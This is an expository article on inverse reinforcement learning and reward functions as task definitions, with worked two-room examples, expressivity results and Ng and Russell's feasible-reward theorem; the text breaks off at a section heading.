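# The reward function as the definition of a task: recovering it from behaviour and keeping it private

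## Tasks, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, and looks for a reward function that would explain that behaviour.

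Few tasks have a rule as clear as the one for chess. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what the reward should be. Driving is even harder. To write down a reward for it, a designer would have to list everything that matters on a road and then, as Jordan Alexander (2018) remarks in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Recordings of people driving, however, are easy to get.

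### The model of a task

Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning both model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the probability of each next state for every state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, measuring how good it is at that moment.

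A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor, gamma (γ), once for every step of delay. Gamma is a number between 0 and 1. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each starting state if the agent follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

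Take a world of two rooms, A and B. The agent can stay or switch, and both actions always work. Each step spent in A earns 0, each step spent in B earns 1, and γ is 0.9. An agent that starts in B and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that starts in A and switches at once earns nothing on the first step and then the same stream one step late, which makes 0.9 × 10 = 9. With two rooms and two actions there are only four policies that leave nothing to chance:

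| Policy | Value starting in A | Value starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | 0 | 1 |
| Switch in A, switch in B | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Switch in A, stay in B | 9 | 10 |

The last row is the optimal policy: go to B and stay.

A second way to calculate the same value uses the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Under the optimal policy, an agent that starts in A switches there once, with weight 1, and then stays in B with weights 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which total 9. Multiplying each weight by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, the value of A again. Some texts, including Kang's (2026) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, multiply the weights by 1 − γ so that they add up to one, here 0.1 and 0.9. The occupancy measure depends on the policy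 and the dynamics but not on the reward, so an observer who doesn't know the reward can still estimate the measure from a long enough record of behaviour.

### From a reward to a policy

Listing every policy soon becomes hopeless, since twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million. The usual way round this uses the Bellman equation, which holds for the optimal value function V:

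V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R is the reward function, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum is over all next states s′. The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state that the best action leads to. In the two-room world, the equation for B is 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10, and the one for A is 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10.

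Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess at V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. From a guess of 0 for both rooms, the first sweep gives 0 for A and 1 for B, the second 0.9 and 1.9, and the third 1.71 and 2.71. The values approach 9 and 10. Rawat and Rust, who call the method successive approximations, explain that each sweep multiplies the distance to the true values by at most γ, so the method converges to the same solution from every starting point. They add that it is very slow when γ is close to 1. In the two-room world, it takes 66 sweeps to bring both values within 0.01 of the true ones, and with γ at 0.99 it would take 917.

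The policy is to take the action that attains the maximum in each state. In A, staying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and switching is worth 9. In B, staying is worth 10 and switching is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The choice of action stops changing much earlier than the values do. After a single sweep, with B at 1 and A at 0, switching is already better in A and staying is already better in B, because the choice depends only on the difference between the two rooms' values, which is already correct.

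The reward function and the dynamics together determine the optimal policy, up to ties, but neither is enough alone. Someone who knows that B gives a reward of 1 and A gives 0, but not what the two actions do, cannot say which action to take.

### The claim

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on the "presupposition" that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ..." They neither prove nor test this claim, but they do prove a theorem about which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

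Later writers have tended to drop the qualification. Alexander quotes the sentence without its opening, so it reads as a finding. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams et al., 2022) reports that the reward function "is often considered the most succinct description of a task", which is accurate as a report of opinion. A robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), makes the more guarded claim that identifying the reward may be more informative than learning a policy directly "in certain cases".

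The sentence makes three claims at once, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

"Succinct" here refers to length. The chess reward fits on one line, while a policy for chess has to specify a move for every possible position. In the two-room world, the reward is no shorter than the policy, since each needs two entries. Elsewhere in the paper, in a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, Ng and Russell make the point more mildly. They write that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior", which allows for tasks where it does not.

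"Robust" is the vaguest of the three words, and the sentence does not define it. A natural reading is that a robust definition still works when something is slightly wrong, such as a slippery floor, a noisy sensor or a slightly inaccurate number. Suppose that switching fails one time in ten. The value of A drops from 9 to about 8.9, but the best policy is still to switch in A and stay in B, so in this case the old policy is as robust as the reward.

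"Transferable" means that the definition can be moved to a different environment or a different agent. Suppose someone rewires the two rooms so that the "stay" action moves the agent and the "switch" action leaves it where it is. If an agent that keeps the old policy starts in A, it stays there forever and earns nothing. If it starts in B, it earns 1, then moves to A and stays there. An agent that keeps the old reward function and runs value iteration again with the new dynamics gets 9 and 10, as before.

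The argument that reward functions transfer better than policies goes back to Russell. As Arora and Doshi (2021) report in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning: Challenges, methods and progress*, he held that even slight changes in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, are likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over. The slippery floor example shows that this likelihood depends on the task. The rewired rooms example supports him, although the comparison is a little unfair because only the agent with the reward function was given the new dynamics and another round of computation. The example also assumes that this agent has the true reward function. It is harder to say whether a reward function inferred from behaviour would transfer as well.

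### Where the inverse problem came from

The question of what an observed agent is optimising is older than reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust trace the control-theory version to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Kalman studied linear controllers, which set the control (the thrust of an engine, say) as a fixed linear function of the system's state. Control theorists usually derive such a rule from a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The standard quadratic cost penalises the squares of the deviation from the target and of the effort spent. Kalman started from the rule instead and asked when it is optimal. According to *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020), he found a necessary and sufficient condition.

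This line of work became known as inverse optimal control, but authors disagree on what the term means. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy* defines it as finding the cost function from the optimal policy. Arora and Doshi use it for learning the map from states to actions, which need not involve the hidden reward.

Economists also try to infer preferences from choices, such as which job offers workers accept or which treatments doctors choose. Rawat and Rust describe how Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices led to Rust's 1987 model of sequential choices, in which what a person does today affects their options tomorrow. Economists call this approach structural estimation, and they contrast it with "reduced-form" work, which summarises behaviour without estimating the preferences behind it. The same contrast exists in machine learning between IRL and plain imitation, which copies the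 expert's actions.

Economists' reason for estimating preferences is close to what Ng and Russell mean by calling the reward function "transferable". Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that economists cannot tell from past data what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues, in a study that Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results are simulated and depend on the assumption that preferences stay fixed when taxes change.

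Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning under its present name in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper at a conference on learning theory. Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it two years later.

One of the two uses Ng and Russell name for recovering a reward function from behaviour is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert. The machine infers the expert's reward function from demonstrations and then trains on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight from recorded data, then used the resulting reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. For Google Maps, engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million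 parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes it recommends improved on the earlier ones by 16 to 24 per cent on a measure of route quality. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

The other use of IRL is in the scientific study of animals and people, whose reward functions cannot be looked up and are difficult to write down by hand. Research on foraging bees and on birdsong had used reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour, but the scientists had to supply the reward. IRL would let them estimate it from what the animal does. This is more demanding than apprenticeship, where any of several rewards might make a helicopter fly well, because a biologist wants the reward that the bee is in fact maximising, if there is one.

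### Why recovery means exposure

Neither use requires the agent's consent. The input to IRL is a record of states and actions, plus some knowledge of the dynamics, and a rival or a spy can collect these just as an apprentice can. Someone who watches the agent in the two-room world leave A and stay in B will guess that B gives more reward, but not how much more.

If the reward function really is the transferable part of a task, a guess at it is more useful to an adversary than a recording of the behaviour, because it allows predictions about situations in which nobody has yet seen the agent. Arora and Doshi's list of applications of IRL includes getting past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) uses the same idea to test security. An adversary takes the policy of an agent trained with differential privacy, which adds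 noise to protect secret data, and uses IRL to try to reconstruct the agent's reward function.

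## What a reward function can define, and how briefly

"Succinct" is the easiest of Ng and Russell's three adjectives to test, because we can measure the length of a description. For example, suppose an agent on a 10 by 10 grid moves north, south, east or west and has to reach one particular square. A policy written as a table lists one of four moves for each of the 100 squares. Each move takes two bits, so the table takes 200 bits. The reward function is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so specifying it only requires naming one of the 100 squares, which takes about 6.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100.

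To act on those 6.6 bits, the agent also needs the dynamics and a planner such as value iteration. The dynamics of an empty grid fit on a line or two, but in a maze each of the 180 borders between neighbouring squares may or may not have a wall, so describing them takes 180 bits. Adding the goal makes about 187 bits, before counting the planner, which is little better than the 200 bits for a policy table. The saving is much larger if the agent has to reach many different goals in the same maze, because it needs only one description of the walls, whereas policy tables for all 100 goals would take 20,000 bits.

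The reward is short here partly because the designer has already decided that the task is to reach some square. There are 2^200 possible policy tables, and 6.6 bits can distinguish only 100 of them. A reward function that singles out a randomly filled table will almost always be about as long as the table itself.

A table is a wasteful way to write a policy, however. In the empty grid, "go east or west to the goal's column, then north or south to the goal" is a complete policy for anyone who knows where the goal is. More generally, a program that contains the reward, the dynamics and a planner describes the policy, because it outputs a move for every square. The shortest description of an optimal policy therefore can't be much longer than those three things together. But such a program has to plan before it can move, so whether a policy is longer than a reward function depends on how much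 computation is allowed between reading the description and acting on it.

### Simple rules and hard choices

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) made that allowance precise in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Stuart Russell also co-wrote the original claim. The paper uses Boolean circuits, which pass a string of bits through gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest path. In a constant-depth circuit, the depth stays the same however long the input becomes, although the circuit may get wider and a gate may take any number of inputs. This corresponds to a calculation with a fixed number of parallel steps. The circuit counts as small if its size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.

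A small constant-depth circuit can check whether a string is all zeros by negating every bit and feeding the results into one AND gate. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no such circuit can determine whether the number of ones is even or odd.

Zhu and colleagues use that fact to build an MDP. A state is a string of n bits. An action names two positions, and the environment flips the bits in both (naming the same position twice changes nothing). The reward is 1 when all the bits are 0 and 0 otherwise, so the zero-checker just described computes it. A few layers of gates can also compute the dynamics, because each bit of the next state is the old bit flipped once for each time the action names its position.

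The value function is much harder to compute. Every action changes the number of ones by an even amount, so whether that number is even or odd never changes. The agent can reach 0000 from 0110 in one step, but can never reach it from 0111. A state therefore has a value above zero exactly when its number of ones is even. If a small constant-depth circuit could compute the value, adding one OR gate across its output bits would produce a small constant-depth circuit that tells even from odd, and no such circuit exists. The same argument applies to the optimal Q-function, which gives the return from taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards. At constant depth, both functions need circuits of exponential size.

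Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family, in which part of the state is a pointer and the agent either flips the bit under the pointer or advances the pointer. The value depends on how many bits still differ from a target string. Calculating it would involve taking a majority vote among the bits, which is also too hard for small constant-depth circuits.

These theorems concern the value function, but Ng and Russell compared the reward with the policy. The even-and-odd example has a very short optimal policy, which is to flip the first two ones, or do nothing if there are none. If the number of ones is odd, all actions are equally useless. The proof for the broader family also contains a one-line optimal policy: flip the bit under the pointer if it differs from the target. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports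 the same pattern for MDPs with a regular structure, where the number of actions limits the complexity of the optimal policy but the complexity of the value function can keep growing with the state space.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) compares these three approaches using an example based on 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, where a term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes at least one term in every clause true.

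In the 3-SAT MDP, the state holds a formula, a current assignment and a step counter. On the first step, the agent either gives up or tries. If it gives up, it receives a reward of 0.5 at the end. If it tries, it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 at the end if the assignment satisfies the formula, and 0 if not. Trying is better than giving up exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so anyone who always knew the right first action could solve 3-SAT. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

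Small constant-depth circuits can compute the reward and the dynamics of this MDP. With 30 variables, computing the reward means checking one assignment against the formula, while choosing the first action means determining whether any of more than a billion assignments satisfies it. A short program can compute the policy by trying every assignment, but it is slow, and a fast lookup table would need an entry for every formula. Ng and Russell are therefore right about this MDP, provided that the agent already has the dynamics and that a description counts only if the agent can act on it quickly.

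Both groups looked for the same pattern in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used to train virtual robots. Feng and Zhong trained agents in four environments, recorded up to 300,000 samples of their behaviour and fitted neural networks of several sizes to the dynamics, the reward, the agent's policy and its value function. In every setting the error was largest for the value function, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the dynamics and the reward. Zhu and colleagues, who left out the policy, also found the largest errors for the value function in five environments. Engineers wrote the rewards in these environments by hand as short formulas, so we would expect a small network to fit them. The experiments don't show how long a reward for driving would be.

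Feng and Zhong concede that their ordering does not hold for every MDP. If the reward is zero everywhere, any policy is optimal, including the simplest one, however complicated the dynamics are. They also describe an MDP in which the policy is easy but the value is hard. The agent evaluates a logic circuit gate by gate. To act, it only has to pick a gate whose inputs are ready, but the value depends on the circuit's final output. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) applies this result to training language models and argues that a network that predicts values in a single pass may not have enough sequential steps to get them right.

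### When the policy is shorter

A policy can be shorter than the reward function it optimizes. Suppose a worker presses a button to keep a hundred machines running, and earns the value of everything they produce. Each machine makes a different good, so the worker's reward function is a list of a hundred prices. As long as all the prices are positive, the best policy is "always press the button", whatever the individual prices are.

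*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the complexity of a policy by the mutual information between states and actions, which is how much knowing the state helps predict the action. For the worker at the button, this is zero bits. For a policy on the 10 by 10 grid, it is at most two bits, because there are only four moves. Mutual information does not measure how long the list of instructions is.

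A shorter reward function, which gives 1 for each press and 0 for anything else, has the same optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function. One can always reward only the action that the policy takes in each state, so a reward function never has to be much longer than the policy. But such a reward only repeats the policy, and in the worker's case it is false, because the worker would happily leave the button alone if the machines ran without it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used such rewards to argue that simplicity is a poor guide to an agent's true reward.

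The copying trick only works if the reward can depend on the action. If it depends on the state alone, some very short policies cannot be uniquely optimal. One example is "always switch" in the two-room world. For switching to be strictly better than staying, whichever room the agent is in, each room would need a higher value than the other, which is impossible. The policy is optimal only if both rooms give the same reward, and then every other policy is optimal too.

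### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

All the reward functions so far have been Markov, which means that the reward depends only on the present step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks such functions can capture. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward function.

The answer depends on which of three kinds of task Alice has in mind. It may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, or a ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A ranking of trajectories would let her say, for example, that she wants Bob to reach the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. Abel and colleagues consider all three kinds and prove that each includes examples that no Markov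 reward captures.

In the two-room world, for example, suppose Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one room. Two policies are acceptable: "switch in A, stay in B" and "stay in A, switch in B". She needs a reward function that makes both of them optimal and the other two policies worse, but none exists. The Bellman equation determines the best actions in each room separately, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, staying and switching must be equally good in each room. Then "always stay" and "always switch" are optimal as well.

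Alice's demand still can't be met if she lets one acceptable policy be better than the other but requires both to beat the unacceptable ones. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state would improve it. Changing one action in the weaker acceptable policy turns it into "always stay" or "always switch", so one of those unacceptable policies must be better than it. With the original rewards, for example, no policy does worse than "stay in A, switch in B", which is acceptable.

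Abel and colleagues give a more natural example of the same problem, the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it. Any Markov reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to go north from one square and east from the next. So no Markov reward defines this task, even though it can be stated in six words of English.

Such tasks are not rare. The four policies of the two-room world form 15 possible sets of acceptable policies. For nine of these sets, a Markov reward can make every policy in the set optimal and no others. With three rooms and two actions, this is possible for 27 of 255 sets. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable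 policies became less alike.

They also found an efficient way to construct a reward function when one exists. The requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, with the occupancy measures as weights. Linear programming, a standard method for solving many such inequalities at once, either finds suitable rewards or shows that there are none. For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

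In one experiment, Alice wants Bob to be very cautious near a fire on a grid where he sometimes slips. The usual reward for this grid is short, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, but it defines a slightly different task. A learner trained on it only came close to the policies Alice wanted, while a learner trained on the constructed reward matched them.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a reward function as a notation for preference orderings, and takes these results to show that some orderings cannot be written in it.

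### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers in reinforcement learning work on the assumption that a reward function can express any goal. Richard Sutton called this the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of the numerical rewards an agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to determine exactly when it is true.

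They are unhappy with defining a goal as a set of policies, because then the agent has nothing left to work out. They start instead from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield different histories with given probabilities. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
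|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Refusing to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which is better | The fastest route, subject to a limit on average fuel use |
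| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ | Using each action in exactly one room |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function u that gives a number to each history, such that a better lottery always has a higher expected utility. The fifth is new, and it is what turns utility into reward. Let t·X be the history that begins with step t and continues with X. The axiom then amounts to this:

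u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) [u(X) − u(Y)]

Moving the terms with X to one side and those with Y to the other gives

u(t·X) − γ(t) u(X) = u(t·Y) − γ(t) u(Y)

Since X and Y can be any histories, this quantity is the same for all of them and depends only on the step t. If we call it r(t), then u(t·X) = r(t) + γ(t) u(X), the familiar formula for the return. Bowling and colleagues also published a computer-checkable version of the proof.

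The discount factor in this theorem can vary from step to step. The standard MDP has a single fixed γ, so it covers fewer goals than the axioms allow.

Alice's task in the two rooms breaks the fifth axiom. She wants Bob to switch in B if he stayed in A, and to stay in B if he switched in A, so his choice in A reverses her preference about B. Multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but cannot reverse it.

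The fuel limit breaks independence for a different reason. A fast route that uses too much fuel is unacceptable by itself, but it can become acceptable in a 50/50 lottery with a route that uses very little. Mixing in the low-fuel route therefore changes which option is better.

Psychologists have shown that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem concerns goals, not the behaviour of those who pursue them. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help someone who has to infer the goals from behaviour alone.

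### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate look at three kinds of task that people might really want to set. They require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just pick the best one. In a complicated environment, they argue, the learner will probably never find the best policy, so the order of the others matters.

The first kind of task has several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward gives the right ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. This rules out most other ways of combining objectives, such as maximising the worst-performing one or counting how many reach a threshold.

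Suppose Bob starts in A and Alice wants him to divide his time evenly between the two rooms. She scores each policy by the smaller of two totals, the discounted time in A and the discounted time in B. The totals always add up to 10, so the best possible score is 5. Always switching rooms gives totals of 5.3 and 4.7, but Bob can get exactly 5 and 5 by always leaving A and leaving B with probability 8/9. No weighted sum of the totals ranks this policy above all others. If the weights differ, Bob should spend as much time as possible in the room with the larger weight, and if they are equal, all policies are equally good. By the theorem, no other Markov reward will work either.

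Risk causes a similar difficulty. Many people would prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Doing the same with rewards would require a second reward function whose return is a concave function of the first one's return. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when γ is at least 0.5, because if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, but a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

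The proof covers every conceivable trajectory, including those the dynamics rule out. In an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to a state, a suitable reward function can exist. But the designer would need a detailed map of the environment to write that function, and the function would not work in a different environment.

The remaining kind of task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does so. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any particular environment, some Markov reward captures this instruction, but no single reward captures it in all environments. To write the reward, the designer has to work out which states allow a return and list them. On a 10 by 10 grid with one-way doors, the list could take up to 100 bits, one for each square, and the designer would need a new list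 for every new arrangement of doors.

### Enlarging the state

Many of these failures happen because the right action depends on something that the state leaves out, so the obvious fix is to add it. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward captures this if the state does not include the first number, but adding one bit to record that number solves the problem.

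The task "always move in the same direction" takes a little more memory. The state has to record the direction of the first move, or that the agent has not moved yet, which makes five possibilities for each square and 500 states in all. The reward is 0 for the first move and for any later move in the recorded direction, and −1 for any other move. This reward function still fits on one line, while the policy table has grown from 200 bits to 1,000. When the agent has little to remember, enlarging the state makes the reward function even shorter relative to the table.

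*Reward machines* are a general way to do this. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office where an agent has to complete sub-tasks in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it does so. The machine only needs to track how many sub-tasks the agent has completed.

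But the rule for updating the memory becomes part of the dynamics, so the designer has shortened the reward by moving some of the task there. A complete count of the bits needed to specify the task should include that rule, along with the walls of the maze.

The memory can also become very large. A cautious agent needs to know how much it has collected so far, and in the two-room world there are more than a million possible discounted totals after 20 steps. In the most general case, the agent has to remember its whole history. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms then guarantee that a reward function exists, since the reward for each step can be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But on the 10 by 10 grid, there are over a trillion sequences of 20 moves from a single starting square. This reward has a short formula if the utility function does, though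 planning with it may be infeasible. Otherwise, the reward is a list with an entry for every history.

Memory does not help with the instruction to remain able to return to the start. Whether the agent can return depends on the dynamics, and a record of past moves may not reveal it. Skalse and Abate therefore let the reward function take the dynamics as an input. The instruction can then be stated briefly again, but the result is no longer an ordinary reward function.

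Enlarging the state also makes it harder for an observer to recover the reward function, because the observer may not know what the agent remembers. Someone who watches Bob cross the grid from south to north, and assumes the state is just his square, could conclude that he gets a reward for going north, even though he would have been just as happy to go east.

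## Ng and Russell's results: every reward that fits a policy

An observer who does know what the agent remembers is much better placed to infer its reward. Suppose the observer also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in states it never visits, and that the agent is optimal and its reward depends only on the state. Then the only unknown is the reward, which is one number for each state. Ng and Russell begin *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* with this case and determine exactly which rewards fit the policy. There are always infinitely many, so much of the rest of the paper is about how to choose one.

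### The theorem

If the world has N states, the reward function is a column R of N numbers. Each action a has an N by N matrix Pₐ, whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes a in s. A policy may take different actions in different states, but Ng and Russell relabel the actions so that a₁ always means "whatever the policy does here". P₁ is the matrix for a₁, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

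(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The left-hand side is a column of N numbers, and none of them may be negative.

The proof starts with the value of each state under the policy. This is the state's own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads, so V = R + γP₁V. Rearranging gives (I − γP₁)V = R, and therefore

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, because it equals the sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, whose terms shrink towards zero. Row s of P₁ᵗ gives the probability of being in each state t steps after starting in s. Row s of the inverse therefore gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, which is the policy's occupancy measure from s.

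It remains to compare a₁ with the alternatives. An agent that takes some other action a once, and then goes back to the policy, can expect R + γPₐV. The policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation pays in any state:

R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV

The same R appears on both sides because the agent receives the reward of its current state whichever action it takes. Cancelling R and dividing by γ leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV, as Oh shows line by line in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem.

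If a₁ is at least as good as every other action in every state, then V satisfies the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function, so the policy is optimal. If another action is better in some state, an agent that always takes it there does better than the policy, so the policy is not optimal.

If all the inequalities are strict, the policy is the only optimal one. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draws this conclusion from the version with ≥. That cannot be right, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies those inequalities and makes all policies optimal.

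### The condition in two rooms

In the two-room world, the observed policy is to switch in A and stay in B. After relabelling, a₁ means "go to B" and the only other action, a₂, means "go to A". With the rooms in the order A, B, the matrices are:

| Matrix | Row for A | Row for B |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ (go to B) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| P₂ (go to A) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| P₁ − P₂ | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| (I − 0.9P₁)⁻¹ | 1, 9 | 0, 10 |

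The last line contains the discounted visits, so the values are V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B). Each row of P₁ − P₂ subtracts the first from the second, which gives R(B) − R(A). The theorem's two inequalities are identical, and they reduce to

R(B) ≥ R(A)

This is the observer's initial guess, that B gives more reward than A, except that the theorem also allows a tie. If we plot R(A) on the horizontal axis and R(B) on the vertical axis, the rewards that fit the policy fill the half-plane on and above the diagonal. This half-plane contains the true reward, (0, 1), but also (0, 0), (−50, 3) and (7, 7.001). If the observer knows that every reward is between −1 and 1, the possible rewards form a square, and watching the agent rules out half of it.

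The observer would have learned more from other policies. "Always switch" is optimal only if both rooms give the same reward, so the rewards that fit it lie on a single line, R(A) = R(B). The same is true of "always stay", though the rewards on this line are uninformative.

### The shape of the feasible set

The feasible reward set contains every reward that makes the observed policy optimal. With N states and k actions, the theorem describes it by N(k − 1) linear inequalities. The sum of two feasible rewards is therefore feasible, as is any positive multiple of one, and a feasible reward stays feasible if the same constant is added to every state's reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) emphasises that the set is convex, so any weighted average of two feasible rewards is also feasible. Because the set is convex and has flat sides, standard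 optimisation methods can search it quickly, even when it has thousands of dimensions.

A more recent paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), describes the same idea with occupancy measures. A reward r is in the feasible set if no other policy would have earned more than the expert's under r. Formally, r · (d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every occupancy measure d that some policy can produce, where d_e is the expert's. Starting in A, the expert's policy "go to B" has discounted visits of 1 to A and 9 to B, while "always stay" has 10 and 0. The differences are −9 and 9, so 9R(B) − 9R(A) ≥ 0, which gives the same half-plane as before.

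The theorem is stronger than the half-plane suggests. The half-plane only puts the two rooms in order, but in larger worlds the inequalities can also limit how much better one state is than another. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a small grid, with γ at 0.9, where all white cells share one reward, w₀, and all shaded cells share another, w₁. The example policy is optimal exactly when w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. An observer can therefore tell from the agent's route alone that the penalty for a step in a shaded cell is at least about two and a half times the penalty for a step in a white one. Neither reward can be positive, since the agent would then put off reaching the end to collect more.

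If the reward may depend on the action as well, R no longer cancels in the proof and the feasible set grows. Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the 2000 paper, calls the extension simple, and the algebra is. In the two-room world there are now four unknown rewards but still only two inequalities:

R(A, stay) ≤ 0.1 R(A, switch) + 0.9 R(B, stay)

R(B, switch) ≤ 1.9 R(B, stay) − 0.9 R(A, switch)

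The true reward satisfies Ng and Russell's conditions, but so does a reward that copies the policy by giving 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other. The observer can no longer even conclude that B is the better room, because under the copying reward an agent earns as much for leaving A as for staying in B.

### Choosing one reward by linear programming

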